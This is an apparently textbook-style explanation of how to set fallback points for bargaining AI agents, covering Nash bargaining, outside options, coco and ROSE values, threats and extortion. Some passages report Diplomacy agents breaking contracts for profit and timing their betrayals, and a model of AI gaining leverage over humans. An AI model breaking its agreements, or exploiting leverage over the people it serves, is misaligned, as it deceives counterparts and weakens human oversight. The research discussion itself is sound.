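The right fallback also depends on how the talks can end. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the agents want to agree because delay leaves them worse off, and in the other because the talks may break down. As the loss from delay or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible, both versions lead to the Nash division. The disagreement point is the agents' income during the talks in the first version and their income after a breakdown in the second.

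In the version with a risk of breakdown, each refusal ends the talks with probability q, leaving A with a and B with b. T is the total to be shared, x is what A keeps when A proposes, and y is what B keeps when B proposes.

1. If B refuses A's offer, B gets b with probability q and otherwise proposes next and keeps y. A must match this, so T − x = qb + (1 − q)y.
2. By the same reasoning, T − y = qa + (1 − q)x.
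3. Solving the two equations gives x = (T − b + (1 − q)a) / (2 − q).

With fallbacks of 30 and 10, A gets 61.6 if q is 0.1 and 60.15 if q is 0.01. As q approaches zero, the division approaches an equal split of the joint gain.

The same equations describe delay. Suppose an agreement brings in T per day and the agents earn a and b per day until they agree. Then q is the weight each agent puts on today's income, as a fraction of the weight it puts on all its income from today onwards.

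An outside option works differently because the agent decides whether to take it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which an agent may leave after refusing an offer. Suppose two equally patient agents are dividing 100, earn nothing during the talks, and lose almost nothing from delay. Without outside options, each gets 50. If A could leave for 30, nothing changes, because A does better by staying and B knows it. If A could leave for 60, B has to offer 60 to keep A but has no reason to offer more.

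| A's outside option | Division if A can choose to leave | Division if the designer enters the option as A's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 / 50 | 65 / 35 |
| 60 | 60 / 40 | 80 / 20 |

The mistake therefore reduces B's payoff by 15 in the first case and 20 in the second. The same reasoning applies when delay reduces payoffs more, although the numbers change. If each refusal reduces all payoffs by a tenth and A makes the first offer, A gets 52.6 when the option is worth 30 and 64 when it is worth 60.

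Economists often made the mistake of entering outside options as fallbacks. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared this practice with the prediction that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would really take it. The prediction performed better in their experiment.

The prediction depends on when an agent can leave. In the game above, an agent can leave only after hearing an offer, so its counterpart always has a last chance to keep it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Shaked found several equilibria for a game in which an agent can leave after its counterpart refuses its offer, as in markets where traders close deals quickly by telephone. A claim to be making a final offer is credible in only some of these equilibria. Software agents can often close a connection at any moment. A platform that lets them leave only after hearing an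 offer makes the division easier to predict.

Many deployments have both income during the talks and outside options. The designer can first split the joint gain using the income during the talks, then check whether either agent has an outside option worth more than its share. If so, that agent receives the value of its option and the other gets the rest. For example, if A earns 30 and B earns 10 during the talks, the first step might give A 60 and B 40. If another customer would pay B 45, B gets 45 and A gets 55. Using 45 instead of 10 as B's fallback in the first step would have given B 57.5.

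### Honest errors

Under the equal split, an honest error of 10 in estimating one agent's fallback shifts the division by 5. Equal errors in the same direction cancel, so if a simulation overestimates both fallbacks by 10, the division stays at 60 and 40. If it overestimates A's by 10 and underestimates B's by 10, A gains 10.

These errors only move money from one agent to the other. But when the joint gain is small, errors can also prevent a good deal. Suppose the true fallbacks are 50 and 40, and the agents would gain 10 by agreeing, for a total of 100. If the designer overestimates each fallback by 6, they add up to 102, which leaves nothing to divide, and the agents lose the 10. An underestimate can have the same result. If the designer enters 35 for A, the rule gives A 47.5, and A refuses because it can earn 50 alone.

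Suppose that the errors in the two fallbacks are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10, and that each agent knows its own true fallback and refuses anything lower. If the joint gain is 60, almost every deal goes through. If it is 10, the entered fallbacks exceed the total about 24 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent of good deals fail once the cases where an agent refuses its share are included. A designer can save some of these deals by rechecking the figures when the fallbacks exceed the total only slightly. Agents that exaggerate on purpose cause the same damage, but honest errors do not consistently favour the agent that makes them.

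### Simulating play without a contract

A designer with a good model of the environment can estimate fallbacks by simulation. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues did this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and then all move at once on a map of Europe. The agents used two trained functions rather than language models. One function suggested likely moves for each player, and the other estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position.

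To estimate what two agents would get without a deal, the program picked a good selfish move for each from a sample, combined these with sampled moves for the other five players, and averaged the resulting chances of winning. It valued possible contracts the same way, except that each contract fixed the two agents' next moves, and then used the Nash rule to choose among them.

Kramár and colleagues noted that this estimate leaves out the contracts an agent can sign with other players if it fails to agree with one. They added a step that finds the best contract for each pair of players and moves each agent's fallback against one partner towards its best deal with someone else. The program repeats this step, with a damping factor to stop the estimates swinging back and forth. Agents using this method won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that played the same way but could not negotiate. With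 a simpler method, in which each pair could only agree not to attack each other, agents won up to 1.56 times as often.

Those results are for binding contracts. When agents could break contracts, those that did so whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as those that kept their word. The simulation had compared a deal with no deal, but left out the case where one agent honours the deal and the other breaks it. That can leave the honest agent worse off than having no contract.

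Retaliation removed most of the advantage of breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues built agents that responded to a breach by trying to lower the offender's chance of winning for the rest of the game. They then tuned another agent to choose the best moments for breaking contracts against six of these. It kept at least 99.7 per cent of its contracts and won only 1.0 to 1.7 per cent more often than its opponents. In the version with peace contracts, where games lasted an average of 101 turns, it first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, when its opponents had less power to retaliate. Retaliation also harms the agents that carry it out, and they found that a population of retaliating agents was close to stable, but not fully so.

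Diplomacy suits this method unusually well because the program had the exact rules and a trained model of how the other players behaved. A purchasing agent rarely has anything comparable for predicting what a supplier will do after talks fail.

### A fallback fixed by a deadlock rule

A designer who controls the resource can decide what happens if talks fail and tell the agents in advance. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) tested this with two language-model agents that bargained over shares of a road, one representing autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven vehicles. Both agents used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google.

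In each round, both agents claimed a share of the road. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, each group got what its agent had claimed. Otherwise the talks went to another round, up to a total of five, and each round after the first reduced the value of the outcome by 10 per cent. If the agents still disagreed after the fifth round, each group received road in proportion to its traffic density. The prompt included this rule at the start and again in the last round.

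The 1,080 trials covered 45 traffic mixes and four combinations of objectives, each with and without a background text on traffic flow and safety, with three trials per setting. With the text, two agents told to get as much road as possible agreed in 32 per cent of trials, while two agents told to find a fair division agreed in 99 per cent. When only one agent was told to find a fair division, the rate was 84 per cent if it represented the autonomous vehicles and 55 per cent if it represented the human-driven ones. Agents told to be fair often claimed too little, and more than a quarter of their agreements left at least a fifth of the road unused.

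The deadlock rule's strengths are that both agents know it, it depends on measurable quantities, and an agent cannot improve its fallback by claiming more. But the two fallbacks always add up to the whole road, so no joint gain is left by the fifth round. At that point, any agreement that gives one agent more than its fallback gives the other less. Deadlock is worse than early agreement only because of the delay, which reduces the value of the road to 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so agents that agree in the first round gain 0.344 together.

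This joint gain is the same for every traffic mix, so it cannot explain why some mixes were much harder than others. With the background text, the two aggressive agents agreed in 35 per cent of trials when the densities differed, but in only one of 15 trials when the densities were equal.

The fallbacks help to explain the terms of the agreements. With densities of 0.7 for autonomous vehicles and 0.2 for human-driven ones, the fallbacks are 78 and 22 per cent of the road, worth 0.51 and 0.15 after the discount for delay. An equal split of the gain from agreeing in the first round would therefore give the autonomous vehicles 68 per cent, less than their proportional share of 78 per cent. Agreements between aggressive agents showed a similar pattern. On average, autonomous vehicles got 9 percentage points less than their proportional share when they were in the majority and about 5 points more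 when they were in the minority.

One trial with these densities ended in deadlock. The agent for autonomous vehicles lowered its claim from 85 to 65 per cent over the five rounds, while the other agent raised its claim from 30 to 50, so the total stayed at 115. In the last round, the first agent claimed less than it would get from deadlock, and the second claimed more than twice its fallback. Stating a fallback in a prompt does not ensure that an agent will take it into account when bargaining, and an agent that ignores its fallback may also accept a contract that loses money.

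In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), 750 of the 1,080 trials ended in agreement. In all 330 failures, at least one agent responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its claim, compared with 2.7 per cent of the successful trials. This does not show that raising claims caused the failures, because talks that were already going badly lasted longer and gave the agents more chances to raise their claims.

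Other parts of the prompt can also undermine the deadlock rule. The background text described human-driven vehicles as needing more space, while the rule depended only on density. Without this text, agreement rose from 55 to 70 per cent in the trials where only the agent for human-driven vehicles had a fair objective. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the text gave this agent a justification for larger claims.

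These results come from one small model, so other agents may behave differently. But the joint gain vanishes because of the rule itself. A designer could give each side only 80 per cent of its proportional share after a deadlock. This would preserve a reason to agree in the last round, but it would waste a fifth of the road whenever the talks failed.

### Fallbacks that change over time

An accurate fallback can become outdated when the feasible outcomes change. In an approach Sákovics helped develop, the disagreement point depends on the feasible outcomes and on how an open conflict over them would end. The road rule works this way, since an extra lane would increase both groups' fallbacks. A designer who had entered fixed amounts would have to revise them.

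One side's growth can change both fallbacks. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this for humans and a population of AI systems that divide one unit of resources, with humans receiving a share x and the AI side the rest. The AI side is fully productive only if humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it uses. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level, so θ measures how independent it is of humans.

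Let κ be the AI side's output per unit of resources at full productivity, and let θ be the fraction of that productivity it keeps without human help. If the AI side does not care about humans, its payoff from holding all the resources without their help is κθ. Its payoff from a deal that gives humans a share x and keeps it fully productive is κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if 1 − x > θ, so humans can get at most 1 − θ. The AI side's capability, κ, cancels out, so humans lose bargaining power in this part of the model when the AI side needs them less, even if its output per unit stays the same.

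If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, humans need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If a quarter is also enough to keep the AI side fully productive, a deal can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.75. Humans could get more if they were able to impose losses on the AI side when talks fail, but Mohseni assumes these losses shrink relative to the AI side's output as it becomes more capable.

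The human fallback can also drop below what people had before AI, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Since bargaining guarantees humans only their fallback, they could willingly accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed. A designer who used the no-trade baseline would miss this loss. The conclusion assumes that AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power as it grows more capable. Mohseni defends these assumptions but does not derive them. If AI systems could reach their goals without taking anything that humans have, the human fallback would not drop.

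Expected changes in the fallbacks can also block deals today. Suppose that A and B could invest in a project that raises their total from 100 to 120 but also raises A's fallback from 30 to 70. The split would change from 60 for A and 40 for B to 90 and 30, so B blocks the project. Both would gain if A could commit in advance to taking 75 and leaving B 45. In Mohseni's two-period version, humans can halt the transition to more capable AI, and do so if they expect the later agreement to leave them with less. A binding promise about later shares prevents halts that would leave both sides worse off. Mohseni argues that such a promise is most likely to work if the parties make it while humans still have leverage.

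### What to record with each fallback

A designer should record four things with each figure, so that others can check it and know when to replace it.

1. Source: state which event the figure describes and where it comes from. "A earned 30 a day during two weeks without a schedule, according to the machine's logs" is much easier to check than "A's fallback is 30". A simulated figure needs a note of what the simulation assumed about the other agent.
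2. Date: state when someone measured the figure and what would make it outdated, such as the end of a contract, a change in the total, or a counterpart that no longer needs the agent's product.
3. Uncertainty: give a range and work out what it does to the division. If A's fallback lies between 25 and 35 and B's between 5 and 15, A's fair share of the 100 under an equal split lies between 55 and 65. If the uncertainty is large compared with the joint gain, a person should review the figures before the agents give up on a deal.
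4. Authority: name who may change the figure. This should normally be the principal, or the platform in the case of a deadlock rule, and never the agent or its counterpart during the talks. A figure that appears only in a prompt has little protection, because the counterpart's messages may persuade the agent to disregard it. The software that approves the final deal should therefore hold its own copy and reject any deal that falls below it.

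## Threats, and rules that resist them

Each agent's fallback depends partly on what the other agent does after the talks fail. On the shared machine, B earns 10 if A keeps running its own jobs, but only 5 if A floods the machine with useless requests. Under the equal split, lowering B's fallback by 5 raises A's share by 2.5. If flooding would lower A's own fallback by less than 5, A has a reason to threaten it.

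Theorists call threats fixed when the situation alone determines the fallbacks, and variable when the agents can choose what they will do to each other. Nash extended his theory to variable threats in 1953.

### Nash's game of threats

The game has two stages. In the first, each agent commits to an action it will carry out if the talks fail. It may also commit to choosing that action at random, with stated probabilities. The two agents' actions together determine the fallbacks. In the second stage, the agents divide their gains by the Nash rule. Nash calls the committed action a threat even if it harms nobody, but "conflict action" is clearer here.

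Threats have to be binding. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) explains that players in Nash's cooperative games can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. Without a binding commitment, an agent whose threat failed would drop any conflict action that hurt itself, and its counterpart would know this in advance.

With transferable utility, A's share is (T + a − b) / 2 as before, where T is the best joint total and a and b are now A's and B's payoffs if both carry out their conflict actions. These actions do not affect T, because the agents carry them out only if they fail to agree. A therefore chooses its action to maximize a − b, and B chooses its own to minimize it.

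This first stage is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Such games have a minimax value, the most that A can guarantee itself and the least that B can hold A to. The final division is therefore unique, even when an agent has several equally good conflict actions.

In *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, Osborne and Pitchik study how colluding firms divide their profits. Nash's solution appeals to them mainly because it is unique, whereas models in which firms punish each other for breaking an agreement usually allow a wide range of agreements. They object, however, that the solution does not rest on a well-formulated account of how self-interested firms would behave. A designer of AI agents has a similar worry, since the theory assumes that both agents can bind themselves but does not explain how.

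### The coco value

The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, turns Nash's game into a formula. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, start by splitting every pair of payoffs into two parts. Payoffs of 600 and 80, for example, are the same as 340 for each agent plus a transfer of 260 from the second to the first. The first part is half of the total, and both agents want it to be large. The second is half of the difference, and there they are opponents. The coco values are

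- for A: T/2 + m
- for B: T/2 − m

where m is the minimax value of the game in which A tries to maximise half of its payoff minus half of B's, and B tries to minimise it.

In one example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Seller 1 earns $3 per customer and seller 2 earns $1.

| Profits of seller 1 / seller 2 | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
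|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 at the airport | 120 / 40 | 240 / 200 |
| Seller 1 at the beach | 600 / 80 | 300 / 100 |

The best total is 680, with seller 1 at the beach and seller 2 at the airport. For the competitive part, we halve the difference in each cell, which gives 40 and 20 in the first row and 260 and 100 in the second. Seller 1 does better in the second row whatever seller 2 does, and seller 2 then picks the beach to hold the figure to 100, which is m. The coco values are therefore 440 and 240. In practice, seller 1 works at the beach and pays seller 2 $160 a day to stay at the airport.

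Without a deal, both sellers would go to the beach because it earns each of them more. The conflict actions are therefore what the sellers would actually do, and no one needs to make a threat.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that several older theories of bargaining with variable threats, including Nash's, all give this value when two agents can pay each other. A broader theory in *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) gives the same value for two agents. A computer can find this value quickly from the table of payoffs. But the formula applies only when agreements are binding, the agents can pay each other, and they value every unit of money equally.

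### The price of a jammer

Suppose A and B earn 50 each alone and 120 in total together. They split the joint gain of 20 equally, so each gets 60. Then A acquires a jammer that can disrupt B's connection. Using it would reduce A's earnings by 1 and B's by 20.

If A commits to jamming if talks fail, the fallbacks become 49 for A and 30 for B. A's share is then (120 + 49 − 30) / 2 = 69.5, and B gets 50.5. The threat moves 9.5 from B to A even though A never switches the jammer on. In general, a conflict action that lowers A's fallback by c and B's by d raises A's share by (d − c) / 2.

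B still gets slightly more than the 50 it would earn alone without jamming. If a stronger jammer cut B's earnings by 40 instead of 20, A would get 79.5 and B would get 40.5, leaving B worse off than if it had never met A. B would still accept, because otherwise it would be jammed and earn 10.

Under the coco value, an agent can also gain by building such a device. A should pay up to 9.5 for the original jammer, and B should pay up to the same amount for one that cancels A's advantage. If each device costs 5 to build, both agents build one and return to an even split, but each finishes with 55 instead of 60.

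Under this rule, a threat has no value if carrying it out would lower the threatener's payoff more than the victim's. Suppose that jamming reduced A's payoff by 25 and B's by 20. Committing to jam would then lower A's own share, so A would not commit, and the split would stay at 60 and 60. A rule that uses the payoff each agent can guarantee itself as the disagreement point does not protect B from this threat. B can still guarantee itself only 30 and A can guarantee itself 50, so that rule gives A 70 and B 50. Kalai and Kalai criticise it for ignoring how much a punishment lowers the payoff of the agent that inflicts it.

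However, a threat counts toward the coco value whenever it would hurt its target more than the threatener, even if the threatener would not want to carry it out. The original jammer counts, although A would lose 1 by using it after the talks had failed.

### Should an extra option ever hurt?

Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms for games in which both agents know all the payoffs. The agents must together earn the highest possible total. Adding a fixed sum to one agent's payoffs must add the same sum to its value. An agent that earns more than the other in every outcome must not receive a lower value than the other. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones must not change either agent's value. Gaining an option must never lower an agent's value. This last axiom, monotonicity in actions, is the one that makes threats profitable, because a jammer is an extra option.

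They defend the coco value with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither water it, each gets nothing. The coco value gives each neighbour 3, so the one who doesn't water pays the other 2.

Now suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If the other watered the lawn without payment, the neighbour with the broken sprinkler would get 5, so each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Monotonicity removes that reason, and the coco value still gives each neighbour 3.

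That is a good argument for a shared lawn, but Kalai and Kalai concede that the same payoffs could describe a lawn that one neighbour owns and the other only enjoys looking at. In that case, it seems unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering it. The owner gains 1 by watering, so the demand works only if the owner can credibly threaten to let the grass die. The payoff table does not show who owns the lawn, so a rule based only on the table must treat both cases alike.

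In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous Diffractor rejects monotonicity because an extra option can reasonably hurt the agent that gets it. The example is Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one car has never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Once that car is given a steering wheel, the opponent can start to demand that its driver swerve some of the time.

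### Fallbacks chosen only to be feared

Diffractor's main objection to the coco value is about the disagreement point. Because an agent expects the other side to give way and split the gains, it chooses an action that it would otherwise avoid. If talks sometimes failed, the agent would regret that choice. The rule also rewards threats that mean nothing to the agent making them. If an agent doesn't care whether it takes an action that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid, the victim pays it $500.

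*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a starker case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. They gain nothing by working together, but under the coco value Bob still pays Alice $4,750, which is half of the $9,500 difference between his loss and her cost if she presses it.

Diffractor proposes fallbacks that each agent would want to carry out. One option is a Nash equilibrium of the game without a deal, as in the earlier forecast for the shared machine. Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and neither gains by ignoring its recommendation. A traffic light is an example. Computers can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium can be very hard.

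This solves the original jamming case. A loses 1 by jamming, so it would leave the jammer off, and the split is 60 and 60. But a game may have many correlated equilibria. Each agent will argue for the one that favours it, and Diffractor offers no principled way to choose among them.

The split can also jump when a payoff barely changes. If jamming costs A one cent, A leaves B alone and gets about 60. If jamming earns A one cent, A would jam even without talks, so the fallbacks become 50.01 and 30, and A's share jumps to about 70. A could get this larger share by running jobs that earn only a cent but slow B down.

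A reader of the post replied that a driver in Chicken can adopt a policy of always going straight, so it is not absurd to consider a conflict action chosen for its effect on the other side. The reader also noted that agents might change their preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium, although other rules also reward some changes of this kind.

This reader also suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That is the right aim for a deployment, but agents that always agree produce no data about breakdowns. A designer can collect that data only if talks sometimes fail, or if a test environment lets them fail safely.

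### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed ROSE (random-order surplus extraction), which is meant to resist threats without these sudden jumps. For two agents that can pay each other, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Suppose that one agent has the initiative. It commits to an action, which the other agent can see. If the action is random, the other sees only the probabilities.
2. Left alone, the second agent would respond with whatever earned it the most. The first agent instead pays it just enough to choose the response with the largest total.
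3. The first agent keeps the total minus the most that the second could have earned for itself. This is its extractable surplus, and it picks the action that makes this figure as large as possible.
4. The second agent then proposes the best joint plan overall. The first agent gets its extractable surplus, and the second keeps everything else.
5. Repeat the calculation with the other agent in the lead, and average the two results.

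If s and r are the largest surpluses that A and B can extract, A's value is

(T + s − r) / 2,

and B's is (T + r − s) / 2. This looks like the equal split, but extractable surpluses replace the fallbacks. Neither agent chooses an action in order to hurt the other at any step.

In the hot-dog sellers example, if seller 1 leads, it commits to the beach. Seller 2 could earn 100 there or 80 at the airport, so seller 1 pays it 20 to go to the airport. Seller 1 keeps 580 and seller 2 gets 100.

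If seller 2 leads, it also commits to the beach. Seller 1 would earn 300 there or 240 at the airport, so seller 2 pays it 60 to go to the airport and keeps 140. Sending seller 2 to the airport instead raises the total to 680, so seller 1 proposes this, gives seller 2 the same 140 and keeps 540. The averages are 560 for seller 1 and 120 for seller 2.

The coco values were 440 and 240, so ROSE gives seller 2 half as much as the coco value does, even though nobody made a threat. Seller 2 loses only 20 by leaving the beach but raises seller 1's payoff by 300. ROSE compensates seller 2 for little more than that loss, while the coco value gives it an equal share of the gain. A designer should therefore not treat ROSE as the coco value with the threats removed.

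### The theorem about destructive buttons

Diffractor's central theorem is that every ROSE value of a game stays the same when each agent is given buttons that destroy up to some fixed amount of any agent's payoff, however large that amount is. Pressing a button does not in itself lower the presser's payoff, and an agent can press one alongside any other action.

Suppose there are two agents, and A leads and burns 20 of B's payoff. B's best response is then worth 20 less to B, so A has to pay B 20 less. But the total is also 20 smaller, so the surplus A can extract stays the same. If B leads, A's ability to burn B's payoff does not raise what A can earn for itself, so B does not have to pay A any more than before.

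To apply this to the jamming example, we need to specify how the agents reach a deal. Suppose each names a division of the 120. If they name the same one, it takes effect, and otherwise each earns 50. When A leads, it names 70 for itself and 50 for B, and B can do no better than name the same division, so A's extractable surplus is 70. B can extract 70 in the same way, so the split is 60 and 60.

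Now suppose A can jam B whatever B does. If A names the same division and jams, B's best payoff falls to 30 and the total falls to 99. This leaves A a surplus of 69, so the jammer does not help A. The split remains 60 and 60, compared with 69.5 and 50.5 under the coco value.

ROSE also avoids the sudden jump in A's share. If A earned one cent from jamming, its share would rise by one cent under ROSE, whereas it rose by about 10 when the fallback was an equilibrium.

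Diffractor has a stronger result for cases where one agent can act and the other can only pay. Suppose a seller can earn at most 41 by acting for itself. ROSE gives it 41, and the buyer gets the rest of the largest total they can earn together. Diffractor proves that no other division rule meets five conditions: it is efficient, gives each agent at least what it can guarantee itself, ignores duplicate actions, ignores destructive buttons, and never gives the seller less for having more actions.

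1. Start with a game in which the seller has one invented action that produces exactly the ROSE payoffs, plus any of its real actions that are at least as good for the buyer. The seller can guarantee itself 41 and the buyer can guarantee itself the rest, so the rule has to choose these payoffs.
2. Add destructive buttons. By assumption, nothing changes.
3. Add the seller's other real actions. Each has the same effect as the invented action combined with some destruction, so again nothing changes.
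4. Remove the invented action and the buttons. The seller has lost options, so it cannot get more than 41. Its best real action still earns 41, so it cannot get less either.

When both agents can act, Diffractor knows of a similar proof but finds its conditions less convincing. The case for ROSE then rests on its properties, and Diffractor is unsure that ROSE is the right rule.

### Conditional threats

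The theorem covers only damage that happens regardless of what the other agent does. Most real threats are conditional, since A would normally announce that it will jam B only if B refuses. Diffractor points out that ROSE still rewards such threats.

Suppose A can deploy a program that proposes a division and jams B only if B rejects it. B now gets 30 if it rejects, so A can propose 90 for itself and 30 for B. B accepts, so A never jams and the total remains 120. A's extractable surplus rises from 70 to 90, while B's stays at 70. A gets (120 + 90 − 70) / 2 = 70, slightly more than under the coco value.

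| A's jammer | Coco value (A / B) | ROSE value (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Costs B 20 whatever B does | 69.5 / 50.5 | 60 / 60 |
| Costs B 20 only if B refuses | 69.5 / 50.5 | 70 / 50 |
| Costs B 100 only if B refuses | 109.5 / 10.5 | 85 / 35 |

The last row shows what protection against threats remains. Under the coco value, A's payment grows without limit as the threatened damage grows. Under ROSE, an agent cannot get more than the best payoff available to it without side payments. Here A can name at most the whole 120 for itself, which gives it 85 after averaging, and threatening more than 50 in damage gains it nothing further.

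If B had an equally strong conditional threat, the split would return to 60 and 60. Diffractor has since reported another candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but says much of the work on it is unfinished.

A designer therefore has to decide whether to include "jam B if B refuses" in the list of actions. Including it removes much of ROSE's advantage. If the designer leaves it out, something other than the bargaining rule must prevent A from running such a program. Leaving it out achieves little by itself, because a language-model agent can express a conditional threat in a single sentence.

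### The baker's cent

A reader of the ROSE proposal objected that it would ruin an honest baker. The baker has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker earns nothing either way, so under ROSE the customer pays one cent, just enough to make the baker prefer handing over the loaf. If the loaf is worth $5 to the customer, the coco value sets a price of $2.50.

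The same reader offered a partial answer, which is to make the deal before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, the customer commits to paying $1.01. A customer who will want bread only half of the time can commit to paying $1.01 whether or not they want it, or $2.02 only if they do. That covers the ingredients, but the baker's expected profit is still only one cent.

ROSE does not always give sellers such a low price. Diffractor notes that if one agent values an object at $5 and the other at $13, ROSE sets the price at $9. The price depends on how the sale is modeled, and a bakery can reasonably be modeled in either of two ways. If the loaf changes hands only when baker and customer name the same price, each can extract $5 when leading, and the price is $2.50. If the baker can hand over the loaf without any agreement and the customer can only pay, the price is one cent.

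Something similar can happen when agents share a job. Suppose A and B each choose whether to join the job or work alone. If both join, the customer pays 120 into A's account. Otherwise, each earns 50. A can extract 70 by joining, because B must receive only the 50 it could earn alone. B can extract nothing by joining, because the whole payment goes to A, so the most it can extract is the 50 from working alone. The ROSE split is therefore 70 and 50, which gives A the entire joint gain of 20. The coco value is still 60 and 60. The choice of account should not determine who gets the gain, so a designer who uses ROSE should describe the deal as one that needs both agents' consent.

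### Several answers when agents cannot pay each other

When agents cannot pay each other, ROSE uses an exchange rate between their utilities in place of money. For each efficient agreement, we find the rate at which that agreement gives the largest total utility, then calculate the ROSE value as if the agents could pay each other at that rate. If the result is the agreement we started from, that agreement is a ROSE point.

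The division of one computing day between A, with utility x, and B, with utility √(1 − x), has one such point. Each agent's best payoff is 1. Write v for B's utility, so that 1 − x = v². At that point, one unit of B's utility is worth 2v units of A's. The ROSE condition is that both agents fall equally far short of their best payoffs at this exchange rate:

1 − x = 2v(1 − v).

This gives v = 2/3 and x = 5/9, so A gets 56 per cent of the day. The Nash rule gave A 67 per cent, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave A 62 per cent.

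ROSE depends less on the disagreement point in this example. If B's fallback rises from 0 to 0.3, A's share drops by 6 percentage points to 50 per cent, compared with drops of 14 points under the Nash rule and 10 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Under ROSE, a fallback matters only by limiting how much the other agent could ask for. If no possible agreement gives B less than 0, a threat to push B's fallback below 0 has no effect.

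Other problems have several ROSE points, and the agents may disagree about which to choose. Diffractor suggests they bargain again over the remaining candidates, which should leave less to argue about in each round. But the second round needs its own disagreement point, and Diffractor admits it is unclear what this should be. Even so, every ROSE point is better for both agents than tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite agreement. A platform could fix the choice in advance with a published tie-breaking rule.

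### Refusing to respond to threats

A much simpler policy is for an agent to bargain as if no threat existed and accept the consequences. In the jamming example, B would insist on 60 each whatever A announced. If A believes B will do this, the threat earns A nothing, so A has no reason to buy a jammer.

The policy leaves B worse off if A carries out the threat anyway, because B then earns 30 instead of the 50.5 it would have got by giving in. A also loses, getting 49 instead of 60. If A backs down, B earns 60. In a single encounter, refusing is therefore better for B if the chance that A follows through is below 9.5/30, or about 32 per cent.

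Bob is in a worse position, since he could lose $10,000 if Alice presses the button. In the example, she demands $1,000, so he should refuse only if he thinks the chance that she will press it is below 10 per cent, unless his refusal also affects later threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* focuses on such cases because carrying out a threat could cause enormous harm. A policy that makes threats rare may still be bad if the few that remain are catastrophic.

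Refusal can even help the threatener if others are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of an extorter with twenty targets. If one refuses, the extorter can punish that target, who bears the loss, and show the other nineteen that the threat is real. With Alice's button, punishing one target costs $500, while nineteen payments of $1,000 bring in $19,000, so the threats continue despite the refusal.

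The policy works much better if most targets follow it. If all twenty are known to refuse, the extorter earns nothing and pays $500 for each threat it carries out. Copies of a software agent have an advantage over people here because one developer can give thousands of them the same policy. The extorter must still learn about the policy before it commits itself. Otherwise both sides may rush to commit too early, and each will then carry out a plan it made expecting the other to yield.

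An agent can also reduce the damage from threats by adopting a harmless substitute goal, called a surrogate goal, in the hope that threats will target it instead of the agent's real goals. A written instruction to refuse threats is easier to provide, but only tests can show whether a language model will follow it under pressure.

### Telling a threat from a refusal to deal

An agent must recognise threats to ignore them. Jamming is easy to recognise as a threat, because it lowers A's payoff by 1 and brings A nothing unless B gives in.

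Many refusals are harder to classify. A baker who throws away a loaf rather than sell it for a cent gains nothing from that loaf, but a baker who always accepted a cent would soon have no customers at the normal price. Protecting future income is a legitimate reason to refuse, but the refusal also works as a threat does, by making customers expect to lose their bread if they do not pay. An agent that treated every such refusal as a threat would offer its suppliers almost nothing and lose many good deals.

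*Is that a threat?*, a philosophical paper that models threats as moves in a game, distinguishes them from warnings. A person may warn someone that their mother will be furious without planning to make her angry. When a software agent says "Your jobs will stop at midnight", it is giving a warning if the machine's owner has scheduled maintenance, but may be making a threat if it controls the schedule itself. The agent that receives this message needs to know who controls the action, which it can't tell from the wording.

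People also disagree about what would happen by default, so each side can describe its own position as normal and the other's as extortion. *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example. For the Americans, the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, so the Soviet Union was violating it. For the Soviets, the default was that countries could place missiles in allied territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a dispute over a pay cut, a union may point to the company's long record of decent pay, while managers point to the need for a profitable company.

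Agents on a shared machine could have the same argument. A might say it has always run a thousand jobs an hour, while B says A's fair quota is a hundred. If A says it will return to a thousand unless B pays, whether that is a threat depends on which number is the default, and the definition of a threat does not specify this. Logs help only if both principals accept that past use gives A a right to continue.

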